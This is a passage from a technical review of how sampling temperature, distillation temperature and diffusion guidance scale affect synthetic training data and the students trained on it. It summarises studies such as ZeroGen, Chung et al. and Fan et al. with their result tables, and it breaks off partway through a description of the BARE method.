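|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39.9% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% |
| 0.75 | 41.7% |
| 1 | 28.9% |
| 1.5 | 0% |

Up to 0.75, the differences are small enough to be noise. If every problem counts equally, 0.5 beats 0.75 by one problem. The 13-point drop at T = 1 is much larger. For this model, the correctness argument supports staying below 1 but gives no reason to go far below it. The length limit may explain part of the drop, since the fragile models in La Rosa's tests failed at high temperatures mainly by running on or never giving an answer. The table covers only the teacher's answers. Cui and colleagues did not train students on them, and they say their pilots do not establish a best temperature.

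### What students learned from more and less random data

In an early study, *ZEROGEN*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022) compared the correctness of generated data with the performance of students trained on it. They used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to generate labeled training sets from prompts alone. They then trained small students on this data, including DistilBERT, a compact pre-trained model. They varied the decoding method, from greedy decoding to top-k and top-p sampling, but not the temperature. To estimate how many examples were correct, they used a larger model trained on the human-made versions of the datasets.

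The three tasks below are classifying movie reviews, judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (inference), and finding an answer in a passage. All figures are percentages, and the student model is DistilBERT.

| Decoding | Reviews: correct data | Reviews: student | Inference: correct data | Inference: student | Answers: correct data | Answers: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
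| Greedy | 99.7 | 74.4 | 83.2 | 63.6 | 31.1 | 24.2 |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 94.5 | 79.5 | 74.0 | 71.8 | 18.7 | 25.7 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 84.9 | 83.7 | 64.3 | 70.4 | 14.6 | 24.7 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 63.4 | 70.6 | 13.3 | 23.9 |

More varied decoding made the data less correct in every task. This mattered most in inference and question answering, where students did best with the narrow top-5 setting. Ye and colleagues suggest that data for these tasks is harder to generate because each text must satisfy several conditions at once. A question, for example, has to fit both the passage and the chosen answer. Greedy decoding gave the most correct data in all three tasks but never produced the best student, so the results favor a little randomness over either none or a lot.

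Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text*, varied temperature itself. They adapted an 8-billion-parameter model to real movie reviews using differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the output reveals little about any one review. They sampled synthetic reviews from this model, trained two classifiers on them and tested the classifiers on real reviews. One was BERT, which had already learned from a large body of text, and the other was a small convolutional network (CNN) trained from scratch. Without truncation, their accuracy was:

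| Sampling temperature | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80.7% | 78.4% |
| 0.8 | 84.7% | 82.2% |
| 1.0 | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| 1.2 | 87.1% | 77.4% |
| 1.4 | 84.1% | 60.0% |

T = 1 was the best setting for the CNN and close to the best for BERT. Kurakin and colleagues do not recommend changing this default, because tuning the sampler brought only modest gains. They found that a temperature below 1 "never seems to help". This fits the fidelity argument, since the generator had learned from the same kind of reviews that the students would face, but not the correctness argument, which implies some benefit from sampling below 1.

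The CNN's accuracy collapsed at T = 1.4 mostly because of unlikely tokens in the tail of the distribution. When the sampler kept only the 100 most likely tokens, accuracy at that temperature was 83.3%, nearly as high as at T = 1. BERT reached 86.5% with the same restriction. Slightly higher temperatures could therefore help when truncation removed the least likely tokens, which weakens the case for treating 1 as an upper limit.

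Both studies used generators much weaker than current models, and their students were small classifiers. Later work has tested whether low temperatures help when a large model teaches a smaller one to reason. Yan and colleagues sampled 50,000 mathematics solutions each at T = 0.6 and T = 1 from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set. They tested the students on AIME, a mathematics competition with one right answer per problem. The T = 1 student scored 83.1% on the 2024 problems and 76.1% on the 2025 problems, compared with 81.7% and 71.9% for the T = 0.6 student.

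With a different teacher, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, and 25,000 solutions at each temperature, T = 1 was 3.9 points ahead on the 2024 problems and 1.1 points behind on the 2025 ones. So sampling below 1 had no clear advantage, even in a task where correctness matters a great deal. These teachers are far larger than the one in the pilot by Cui and colleagues, and may lose much less accuracy at T = 1. In automated answer grading, however, low temperatures have given stable gains.

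The students learned the low-temperature solutions faster and reached a lower training loss. Yan and colleagues think this suggests that varied data is harder to learn, which may be true. But the loss includes H(s), which is normally larger for more random data, so some of the difference would remain even if both students learned their data perfectly. A developer who chose the temperature by training loss would have picked the worse of the datasets generated by gpt-oss-120b.

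Using both temperatures, first 0.6 and then 1, gave the best results. With 100,000 solutions from gpt-oss-120b in total, this order gave 85.2% and 81.3%, while the same number sampled only at T = 1 gave 83.1% and 78.9%. The fidelity argument does not account for this effect, because it assumes a student that can learn any distribution from unlimited data. A real student has limited capacity and a limited number of examples, and may benefit from starting with the more regular ones.

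### The temperature inside the distillation loss

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that setting the temperature in the distillation loss, τ, to 1 gave the lowest student loss at every size tested. This is not strong evidence for sampling at T = 1, because τ is not the sampling temperature. The students learned from existing web text, with the teacher supplying its full probabilities for each next token.

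The test covered four students with 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters, teachers with up to 7.75 billion, and values of τ from 0.5 to 10. Performance was worse when τ was above 3, especially in small students, and when it was below 1. Busbridge and colleagues explain that a sentence usually has many valid continuations and the aim is to pass on the teacher's "understanding of the ambiguity of language". They believe τ = 1 does this best because it keeps the teacher's probability ratios.

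This reasoning resembles the fidelity argument, but the experiment does not test that argument. Changing τ leaves the student's target the same, so it affects only which errors a limited student makes in trying to reach it.

Busbridge and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the sampling question, in which they trained the student on truncated versions of the teacher's probabilities. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens raised the student's loss on real text by 0.11 nats (0.16 bits) per token, and a top-p of 0.9 raised it by 0.13 nats. Real data removed nearly all of this harm. When they kept 128 tokens but gave 30% of the weight in the loss to the actual next token in the text, the student came within 0.01 nats of one trained on the full distribution.

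In later studies, τ = 1 is not always best. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) reports that τ values of 0.25 to 0.5 work well on mathematics when a model continues its pre-training with a teacher. On HumanEval, τ hardly matters when the student gets 64 or more attempts per problem.

Other studies use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. The student samples at one temperature, and a separate temperature applies to the teacher's scores. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) compared three combinations with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student and found that setting both to 1 worked best. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested a Qwen model of the same size and found almost the same accuracy with both temperatures at 0.6 (35.4%) as with both at 1.1 (35.3%), but only 32.3% when the student sampled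 at 1.1 and the teacher scored at 0.6.

### When the generator is narrower than real data

In the fidelity argument, T = 1 is the neutral setting. Critics mainly reply that a generator's output at T = 1 may already be much narrower than the real data, and that training on it passes this narrowness on to the student. They especially blame instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

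*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this narrowing with the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token and roughly counts the plausible next tokens at each step. In samples from Llama models at T = 1 with a top-p of 0.9, instruction-tuned and otherwise aligned versions had a branching factor two to five times smaller than that of the base models. At the start of a response the gap could be tenfold, with 12 effective choices in the base model and 1.2 in the tuned one.

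Requests for a random choice show the effect most clearly, because the right distribution is known. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) computes the exact probability of each answer when a model has to pick a whole number from 1 to 30. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model's distribution was less uniform at T = 1. In one pair, the base model's most likely number was 17, with a probability of 0.178, while the tuned model gave 15 a probability of 0.993.

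Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. In 200 calls at a temperature of 1, it answered A every time. They also tested OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released the versions from each stage of training. They measured how far its answers were from the requested distributions on a scale from 0, a perfect match, to 1, no overlap. The distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after fine-tuning on example responses, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Continued pre-training without instructions did not increase this distance in a Qwen model.

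These findings undermine the claim that T = 1 is neutral for an instruction-tuned generator, but they do not show that a higher temperature would fix the problem. On some of Jang and colleagues' prompts, the top logit was 14 higher than the second. A 70/30 split between those two tokens would require 14/T = ln(0.7/0.3), or a temperature of about 17. The service they used allows at most 2, and at 17 almost every token would come from the tail. Picking a number is also an unusual task, and base models do it poorly too, although there is separate evidence that longer generated texts lack variety.

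Supporters of T = 1 can answer the objection in some cases by choosing a different generator. A base model, or one fine-tuned on real examples of the kind needed, is more likely to match the data at T = 1, and Kurakin and colleagues used a generator of this kind. Supporters can also argue that human variety is the wrong target when the aim is to copy a strong teacher's reasoning, or when each question has a single right answer. Neither defense applies in the common case where a developer asks an instruction-tuned assistant for thousands of varied restaurant reviews. The derivation then gives no reason to prefer T = 1, and the developer has to find the best temperature by comparing the reviews, or the student models trained on them, with real data.

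## The case for more randomness

Supporters of more randomness argue that a student model learns little from near-copies of the same example, and that its performance suffers a lot when some kinds of example are missing from the training data. They accept some wrong examples in order to cover the cases the model will have to handle in use.

### Why variety might be worth some errors

Suppose each negative review is about slow service, cold food, noise or a billing error, and the generator picks these topics with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. If temperature acts on the topic as it would on a single token, it has this effect on the rarest topic in a set of 100 reviews:

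| Temperature | Average number of billing errors | Chance of no billing error at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 93% |
| 1 | 2 | 13% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.02% |

Drawing more reviews also helps, but slowly. At T = 0.5, a developer would need about 11,000 reviews to get eight that mention billing errors, the same number as in 100 reviews at T = 2. Most of the others would be about slow service, which the student already classifies correctly as complaints.

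Suppose the higher temperature also makes a random fifth of the labels wrong. Four in five reviews about billing errors are still labeled "negative", so a student that learns the most common label for each kind of review still classifies them correctly. A student that never trained on reviews about billing errors can only predict their labels from words they share with other reviews.

The argument depends on errors being scattered, because a student model learns a consistent mistake as if it were a rule. It also applies best to classifiers, which only have to pick the most common label.

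### An experiment on eight text tasks

Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, tested the argument with text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They had it write labeled examples for eight classification tasks: sentiment in movie reviews, clickbait headlines, emotions in tweets, the roles of sentences in medical papers, requests to a chatbot, and whether sentences are subjective, formal or grammatical. Each prompt named a type of text and a label, such as a movie review with positive sentiment.

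They used temperatures of 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3, without truncation. For each combination of settings, they generated three datasets, usually of 5,600 short texts, and fine-tuned five BERT classifiers on each. They tested the classifiers on the original human-made test sets.

They also ran every temperature with and without logit suppression, a method that lowers the logits of tokens already common in the dataset. The software counted the tokens generated so far and penalized the 100 most frequent. Of these, it subtracted 7.5 from the logit of any token that made up 1% or more of the text, and proportionally less from rarer ones. At T = 1, subtracting 7.5 divides a token's weight by about 1,800, while the smaller penalty on a token that makes up 0.1% of the text roughly halves its weight.

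Temperature sampling does not account for what the dataset already contains. Logit suppression does, by making words from earlier texts less likely, but it can also penalize words that help make a text correct, such as "great" in a positive movie review.

Chung and colleagues measured diversity as the average distance between pairs of texts, after BERT turned each text into a list of numbers. They measured similarity to real data in the same way, by comparing generated texts with real ones. To measure label accuracy, they compared each label with the one given by a classifier trained on real examples, except for movie reviews, where they used GPT-3 with a few examples.

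On average over the eight tasks, a higher temperature increased diversity and lowered label accuracy, and logit suppression had larger effects on both. Yet the noisier data from either method produced more accurate student models than data generated at T = 0.3 without suppression. Students trained on data generated with both T = 1.3 and suppression were 9.4 percentage points more accurate than those trained on data generated with neither, but about as accurate as those trained on data generated at T = 1.3 alone.

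These results show that 0.3 was too low for this generator and these students. They do not identify the best temperature, because Chung and colleagues tested no values between 0.9 and 1.3 or above 1.3. The average student was still less accurate than GPT-3 was when it classified the test texts directly with a few examples in its prompt.

The differences between tasks fit the argument about scattered errors. Logit suppression helped most with clickbait and movie reviews, where the labels were already accurate. It brought almost no gain on grammar, where GPT-3's labels were right only about half the time, no better than chance, so there was no correct majority for the student to learn.

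In the medical task, a higher temperature could even improve label accuracy. When asked for sentences about a paper's background, GPT-3 often began with "The purpose of this study was", which introduces an objective instead. It repeated this mistake many times at low temperatures when the prompt contained no real examples, and raising the temperature made the mistake less common.

The emotional tweets, by contrast, were less diverse on average at T = 1.3 than at 0.7 when generated without real examples or suppression. At 1.3, about 3,000 sentences per dataset began with "I'm so", compared with about 840 at 0.7 and 0.9. At the lower temperatures, tweets often began with "No matter what" and went on to give advice, so no emotion label applied. Making each token more random therefore did not guarantee a more varied dataset, just as it does not guarantee more random whole texts.

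### What the regression weights mean

Chung and colleagues also fitted a linear regression that predicts a student's accuracy from three properties of its training data. Label accuracy had a weight of 0.48, diversity 0.23 and similarity to real data 0.20, and all three were statistically significant. Among datasets with equal label accuracy and similarity, the more diverse ones tended to produce more accurate students.

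Label accuracy does not necessarily matter twice as much as diversity, because the two measures have different ranges. Label accuracy can be as high as 1, while diversity scores reached only about 0.2. Chung and colleagues do not state whether they standardized the measures. If they did not, an increase of 0.1 in diversity, about half its range, predicts a gain of only 2.3 points in student accuracy, which a 5-point fall in label accuracy would cancel.

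Differences between tasks may also inflate the weight for label accuracy. A task that is hard both for GPT-3 to write and for BERT to classify will have low label accuracy and low student accuracy at any temperature. The regression pooled all eight tasks, and Chung and colleagues mention no correction for differences between them.

### Correcting the labels

Their second experiment gives better evidence because it changed only the labels. They replaced every label in the generated datasets with the reference classifier's choice and trained new students. The table shows gains in student accuracy, in percentage points, over training on the low-diversity data with its original labels.

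| Generated data | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.3, no suppression | 0 | about 6 |
| T = 1.3, with suppression | 9.4 | 23.8 |

Chung and colleagues report that correcting the labels in the diverse data improved results by 14.4 points, and that diverse data outperformed low-diversity data by 17.8 points when both had corrected labels. The figure of 6 follows by subtraction.

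Correcting labels thus improved the student models more than twice as much when the data was diverse. One reason is that the diverse data had more wrong labels. But in several tasks, correcting the low-diversity data made its labels much more accurate and hardly improved the students. They learned little from repetitive data even when its labels were right, which is the study's most direct evidence that more randomness helps. Once the labels were correct, adding logit suppression to a high temperature also began to help, so wrong labels had been hiding part of its benefit.

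In Chung and colleagues' experiment, reference classifiers did the relabeling, which the paper presents as a job for people. These classifiers had learned from up to several thousand real labeled examples, so relabeling passed some of that knowledge on to the student models. A developer who had such a classifier would hardly need the synthetic data. The 14.4 points are therefore an estimate of what careful human relabeling might achieve, and people could do better or worse.

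A smaller-scale version used the reference classifiers to relabel only 90, 180 or 270 texts per dataset, then trained simple linear classifiers to extend those corrections to the rest. With 180 relabeled texts, students trained on the most diverse data outperformed GPT-3 on average. This method worked less well on tasks with many classes, where only relabeling every text produced the largest gains. For movie reviews, whose labels were already accurate, it could make the students worse.

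Removing bad texts was less successful than correcting labels. One of the researchers read 360 generated texts per task and marked those that were off-topic or fitted none of the labels. The share of marked texts ranged from zero for the grammar task to 21% for the emotional tweets. For the four tasks with at least five such texts, the researchers then used linear classifiers to remove similar ones from the full datasets. Labels became slightly more accurate and diversity fell a little, but student accuracy did not change consistently, even when the datasets compared were the same size. Chung and colleagues suggest that the filter may have removed useful examples near the boundary between classes, and they describe this part of their work as incomplete.

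*Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (Borchers, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much smaller test with a newer generator, GPT-4o. The team trained BERT to judge whether a tutor's reply took an interest in a student's cultural background. They started with 51 human-graded replies and gradually added up to 250 written by GPT-4o, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. They scored the classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random reply of one class above a random reply of the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

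Borchers and colleagues got their best AUC, 0.774, with 200 replies generated at a temperature of only 0.5, compared with 0.744 for human-graded replies alone. With only 256 test replies, this difference was probably not statistically significant. At higher temperatures, the classifier improved less steadily but for longer as they added examples, as one would expect if near-copies stop being useful sooner.

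### Image classifiers and low guidance

The effects are much larger in image classification, where the usual guidance settings remove a lot of variety. Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (*Fake it till you make it*, 2022) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to replace the photographs in ImageNet-100, a set of about 127,000 images in 100 classes. They generated the same number of images per class, trained a ResNet-50 classifier from scratch and tested it on real photographs. They compared the default guidance scale of 7.5 with a scale of 2, using four kinds of prompt.

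| Prompt | Accuracy, scale 7.5 | Accuracy, scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1% | 63.5% |
| Class name and broader category | 46.9% | 63.4% |
| Class name and dictionary definition | 47.9% | 64.8% |
| Class name, broader category and a varied background | 51.5% | 63.1% |

Lowering the guidance scale raised accuracy by 12 to 20 points. The gain was smallest for prompts that asked for varied backgrounds, probably because those images were already more diverse. On the full ImageNet-1K, with 1,000 classes, the lower scale raised accuracy from 26.2% to 42.9%. In a finer comparison on the smaller dataset, any scale from 1 to 3 worked well.

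Some images generated at low guidance looked unrealistic, and some of those with added backgrounds lacked the object. Sariyildiz and colleagues regard such images as useful randomness, like the random cropping and recoloring that developers routinely apply to training photographs. Their comparison cannot confirm this, because lowering the guidance scale changed both variety and noise. The bad images may have done harm that the greater variety outweighed.

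In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023), Fan, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten times as many images and more settings. They generated 1.3 million images for each of 54 combinations of generator, prompt and guidance scale, and trained a ViT-B vision transformer on each set. Their best prompts combined the class name with captions of real ImageNet photographs. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion with these prompts. Recognizability is how well a strong classifier identifies the intended classes, and diversity is the spread of image features within a class.

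| Guidance scale | Student accuracy | Recognizability | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 54.7% | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 55.0% | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 54.1% | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 51.1% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 47.0% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 7.5 | 40.4% | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 33.6% | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Accuracy was nearly flat at guidance scales from 1.5 to 3 and fell steeply above 4. The students were more accurate when trained on images that a classifier recognized less reliably, which fits the argument for randomness. But lost diversity may not explain the whole drop. Between scales of 7.5 and 10, recognizability and diversity hardly changed, yet accuracy fell by 7 points. Strong guidance also makes images look less natural, so some of the harm at high scales may come from distribution shift that neither measure captures.

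### Rare classes and small datasets

If near-copies are the problem, guidance should matter most for classes with few real photographs. Chen, Zhang and Romero-Soriano (2025), in *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough for Effective Training Image Generation*, tested this on 90 classes from an unbalanced version of ImageNet, where some classes have over 1,000 photographs and others as few as five. They added generated images until every class had 1,280 and trained a ResNet-18 classifier on batches that were half real and half synthetic. They gave the generator the class name and features of real photographs of that class, which they had mixed and partly deleted at random.

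| Guidance scale | All classes | Over 100 photographs | 20 to 100 photographs | Under 20 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.3% | 75.5% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 75.3% | 72.2% | 71.2% |
| 7 | 70.5% | 74.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 63.5% |

Lowering the scale from 10, this generator's default, to 2 added 8.8 points in the rarest classes and 3.5 in the most common ones. In the rare classes, almost all the variety in the student's training data comes from generated images. The difference between scales of 2 and 4 was small throughout.

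The same researchers found the opposite in a second setting. They retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, using between 1 and 16 real examples per class mixed with generated ones. A scale of 10 beat a scale of 2 on all four datasets tested. Chen and colleagues think that when there are few synthetic images, the quality of each one matters more than the variety of the set. The classifier may also have needed only clear examples of the new classes because it had already been trained on varied photographs.

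The evidence from medical images is weaker. *Enhancing Fetal Plane Classification Accuracy with Data Augmentation Using Diffusion Models* reports the accuracy of five classifiers trained on 30,000 generated ultrasound images.

In this 2025 study, four of the five classifiers did better, by 0.5 to 3.4 points, when the generator ran without classifier guidance, and one did 2.7 points worse. After further training on 9,923 real images, guidance made a difference of no more than 0.9 points for any classifier. The suggested cause is that a poorly trained guidance classifier steered the images badly, which has little to do with variety.

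### The remaining gap to real photographs

Lower guidance closed only part of the gap to real data. The best ImageNet-100 classifier that Sariyildiz and colleagues trained on synthetic images scored 64.8%, while the same classifier trained on real photographs scored 87.4%. Generating 50 times as many images raised the synthetic score to 73.3%, and nearly all of that gain came from the first tenfold increase. On ImageNet-1K, training on synthetic images gave a score of 42.9%, while classifiers trained on real photographs scored between 76.1% and 80.1%.

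Fan and colleagues studied the gap by fitting a power law, in which a student's loss L on real images falls with the number of training images D:

L ∝ D^(−k)

A larger k means each additional image helps more. With default guidance and prompts, k was small and the curve was almost flat. Tuning both made the curve much steeper, though still less steep than the one for real photographs. This fits the claim that near-copies add little, since the benefit of more data depended on how varied the data was.

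Across individual classes at a guidance scale of 2, k was larger for those the generator drew recognizably and had almost no relation to diversity within the class. Fan and colleagues conclude that the main remaining problem is that the generator cannot draw some classes correctly. They caution that diversity is harder to measure within one class than over a whole dataset, but once guidance is low, more randomness still seems unlikely to help a class that the generator draws wrongly.

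The size of the gap also depends on the test. When Fan and colleagues tested their students on sketches and artistic renderings of the ImageNet classes, those trained on large synthetic datasets could beat those trained on real photographs. Sariyildiz and colleagues reused their ImageNet-1K student as a feature extractor for ten other datasets, training only a linear classifier on real images for each. The student averaged 68.4%, compared with 65.7% and 66.5% for two models trained on real photographs. A student trained on images generated from the same prompts at a guidance scale of 7.5 averaged only 63.0%.

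Later work closed the gap on ImageNet-100 by giving the generator more detailed input, not by adding randomness. *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026) describes a generator that receives image features computed by a separate vision model. A classifier trained on three times as many synthetic images as there were real ones reached 78.8%, compared with 77.3% for real photographs in the same setup. With a generator that received only class labels, the classifier reached 68.5% at best.

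### Newer generators can be worse

Better image generators do not necessarily produce better training data. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion by training a classifier on 130,000 images from each, generated with class names as prompts. Accuracy on real ImageNet-100 photographs was 59.1% for version 1.4 and 59.2% for 1.5, but 55.9% for version 2.1 and 52.8% for the newer XL. The paper suggests that lower diversity in the later models is the reason, but its comparison did not test this explanation.

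*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen open image generators released between 2022 and 2025, including Flux and Qwen-Image, using them to generate 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes at an already low guidance scale of 2. When the prompts contained only class names, classifiers trained on images from newer generators tended to be worse, even though those generators followed prompts better and their images looked more realistic.

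To find out why, they measured coverage, the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby, and density, which counts how many generated images fall near real ones. The newer models produced a narrow range of attractive images that covered less of the real data. Detailed captions of real photographs improved the classifiers, but the images became even more concentrated, with high density and low coverage.

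Besides being too narrow, the synthetic images reproduced textures less faithfully than shapes. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained some classifiers only on small patches of each image and others only on depth maps, which keep shapes but remove color and texture. The gap between synthetic and real data was much larger for the patches. Since all the generators ran at the same nominal guidance scale, the results leave open whether some newer ones would do better at another setting. They do show that a low scale does not guarantee varied images, because later training can narrow a generator's distribution before guidance has any effect.

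### Undoing a narrowing or adding randomness

Low guidance is not the same as a temperature above 1, although the image results are often taken as support for high temperatures. If a guidance scale of s is roughly equivalent to a temperature of 1/s, lowering the scale from 7.5 to 2 is like raising the temperature from 0.13 to 0.5, which is still well below 1.

Fan and colleagues tested Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, at several guidance scales, including 1, which is ordinary sampling. Students reached 58.5% accuracy at a scale of 1, 61.5% at 1.5 and 60.6% at 2. A little guidance improved accuracy, even though it reduced diversity from 0.81 to 0.72, because it raised recognizability from 0.47 to 0.65. For this generator, the best training images came from a distribution slightly sharper than its own, which supports using less guidance than usual but not adding randomness.

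Chung and colleagues' gains were also relative to a low temperature, 0.3. They went above 1, but their generator had been instruction-tuned, so its output at T = 1 may already have been less varied than human text. A temperature of 1.3 could then have restored some of the lost variety without making the output more varied than real data.

Raising the temperature is an imprecise way to restore diversity. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training data, and that the resulting text was less realistic than the training data.

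The clearest evidence for using a temperature above 1 is the small gain that Kurakin and colleagues found for BERT at T = 1.2, but the same setting made their other student model much worse. Developers who use a temperature of 0.3 or a guidance scale of 7.5 therefore have good reason to try more randomness, but there is much less evidence that raising the temperature above 1 will help.

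## The case that temperature is the wrong control

If nearly every restaurant review from a generator includes a complaint about slow service, raising the temperature will mostly reword that complaint. Researchers who take this view conclude that useful variety has to come from outside the sampler, such as from the prompt, the choice of generator, or seed material (real documents or examples that the developer puts into the prompt).

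Temperature is the wrong control only if it leaves the ideas in a dataset largely unchanged and the alternatives train better student models than a well-chosen temperature does. The first claim has fair support for instruction-tuned generators at ordinary temperatures. The second has less support, because few studies tune the temperature before comparing it with the alternatives.

### Words change more than ideas

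*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares a base model's answers at T = 1 and T = 0.6. At the lower temperature, a measure of distinct word sequences fell by 18%. Diversity of meaning fell by 11% when measured with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and by 3% when measured by whether answers imply or contradict one another. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples cut the embedding measure by 62%. The answers at T = 0.6 were also sampled with a higher top-p (0.95 instead of 0.7), which probably hid part of temperature's effect.

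Computer programs allow a stricter test, because software can compare their structure while ignoring variable names. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) tested a model on a set of programming problems at 12 temperatures from 0.6 to 3. Raising the temperature improved coverage, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts. Coverage peaked at 91.0% at T = 2.6, but the correct programs at that temperature still resembled one another. Their average structural difference was 0.175, compared with 0.264 for a version of the model fine-tuned to give more varied answers, and no temperature closed the gap. The fine-tuned version's coverage was also 5 points higher, though the margins of error overlapped.

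### Invented people and simulated survey answers

In *The Paradox of Stochasticity*, Evstafev (2025) asked three small open models to invent people, each with a first name, last name and date of birth. The temperature ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Across all 889 records, John and Jane made up 68.4% of the first names, and Doe and Smith made up 70.4% of the last names. These two first names dominated at every temperature.

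Rare names appeared mostly at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.7, from which Evstafev concludes that creativity peaks at medium temperatures. This is weak evidence, because it rests on 26 names that each appeared in fewer than nine records. Evstafev also tested no temperature above 1 and trained no student model on the records.

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, gave language models the age, job, politics and other details of real Europeans and had the models answer 18 survey questions about AI in their place. They ran GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and averaged the answers into three scores on a scale from 1 to 4. Changing the temperature from 0.5 to 0.2 or 1 moved no model's average score by more than about 0.02. Replacing GPT with Grok lowered the score for workplace uses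 of AI by 0.41.

Averages over more than 10,000 respondents hide random changes in individual answers, though, because those changes cancel out. Individual respondents' scores at temperatures of 0.2 and 1 correlated at 0.84 to 0.97 with their scores at 0.5, and each score was itself an average of five to eight answers. A student model trained on single answers would therefore be exposed to more change than the averages suggest. Much of the variety in this dataset also came from the respondents' profiles, which were the same at every temperature.

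### Why a peaked generator barely responds

Suppose two generators choose among five topics for a negative review. The broad one gives slow service a probability of 0.40 and each other topic 0.15. The peaked one gives slow service 0.99 and each other topic 0.0025. If temperature acts on the topic as it would on a single token, the share of reviews about anything other than slow service is:

| Temperature | Broad generator | Peaked generator |
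|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.08% |
| 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 1.3 | 65% | 4% |

The peaked generator's other topics become about 50 times as common as temperature rises from 0.7 to 1.3, but they remain so rare that they would hardly affect a student. The earlier entropy formula, dH/dT = Var(z)/T³, leads to the same conclusion. With two tokens whose logits differ by a gap Δ, the variance is p(1 − p)Δ², where p is the probability of the likelier one. As the gap widens, 1 − p shrinks exponentially, much faster than Δ² grows. At T = 1, entropy rises by 0.42 nats per unit of temperature for a gap of 2, 0.17 for a gap of 5, and 0.005 for a gap of 10.

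A much higher temperature would bring the other topics back, but it would increase the weight of tail tokens by a larger factor. Going from T = 1 to T = 2 multiplies the weight of a token with a probability of 0.0025 by 20, compared with about 3,000 for each tail token in the earlier example, so the output can become nonsense before the missing topics return.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation of how assistants become so peaked. They blame typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, raters found the response that a base model considered more probable more helpful on average. Preference training rewards a model for pleasing raters and charges it for moving away from the base model. If α is the strength of the bias and β the strength of that charge, then among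 equally good responses y to a prompt x the trained model's probabilities become

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

This is tempering at T = 1/γ. If α equals β, for example, training squares every probability, as a temperature of 0.5 would. Sampling at T = γ would reverse this if temperature applied to whole responses, as the formula does, but a sampler applies it to one token at a time.

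The peak can also come from particular training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study of one model that habitually wrote about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. The study traced this habit to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data.

Some tuned models are sensitive to temperature. Yang and colleagues compared accuracy on science and mathematics questions at T = 0.6 with a top-p of 0.9 and at T = 1 without truncation. Accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.9% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with a fall from 78.0% to 63.5% for its base model. But for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell from 63.0% to 50.5%. These figures measure accuracy, not variety, so they are indirect evidence at best.

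Another experiment by Yang and colleagues supports changing the prompt rather than the temperature. When they replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens, the number of plausible next tokens jumped, then shrank again as the model continued. Unexpected text in the context can therefore widen a model's choices at the same temperature. Random tokens would make a poor prompt, but the same effect might explain why an unfamiliar document or a new role helps.

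### BARE: a base model drafts and a tuned model edits

*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025), short for Base-Refine, has the most detailed comparison of temperature with another source of variety. In its method, a base model, which has had no instruction tuning, is given three real examples, such as school mathematics problems with solutions, and generates another one. An instruction-tuned model then edits each draft separately, with a prompt to keep the theme, fix errors and match the style of the examples. The base model is meant to supply variety and the tuned model quality. Both models run at T = 0.7.

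Zhu and colleagues measured variety by turning every example into an embedding e and averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of n examples:

S = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} cos(e_i, e_j)

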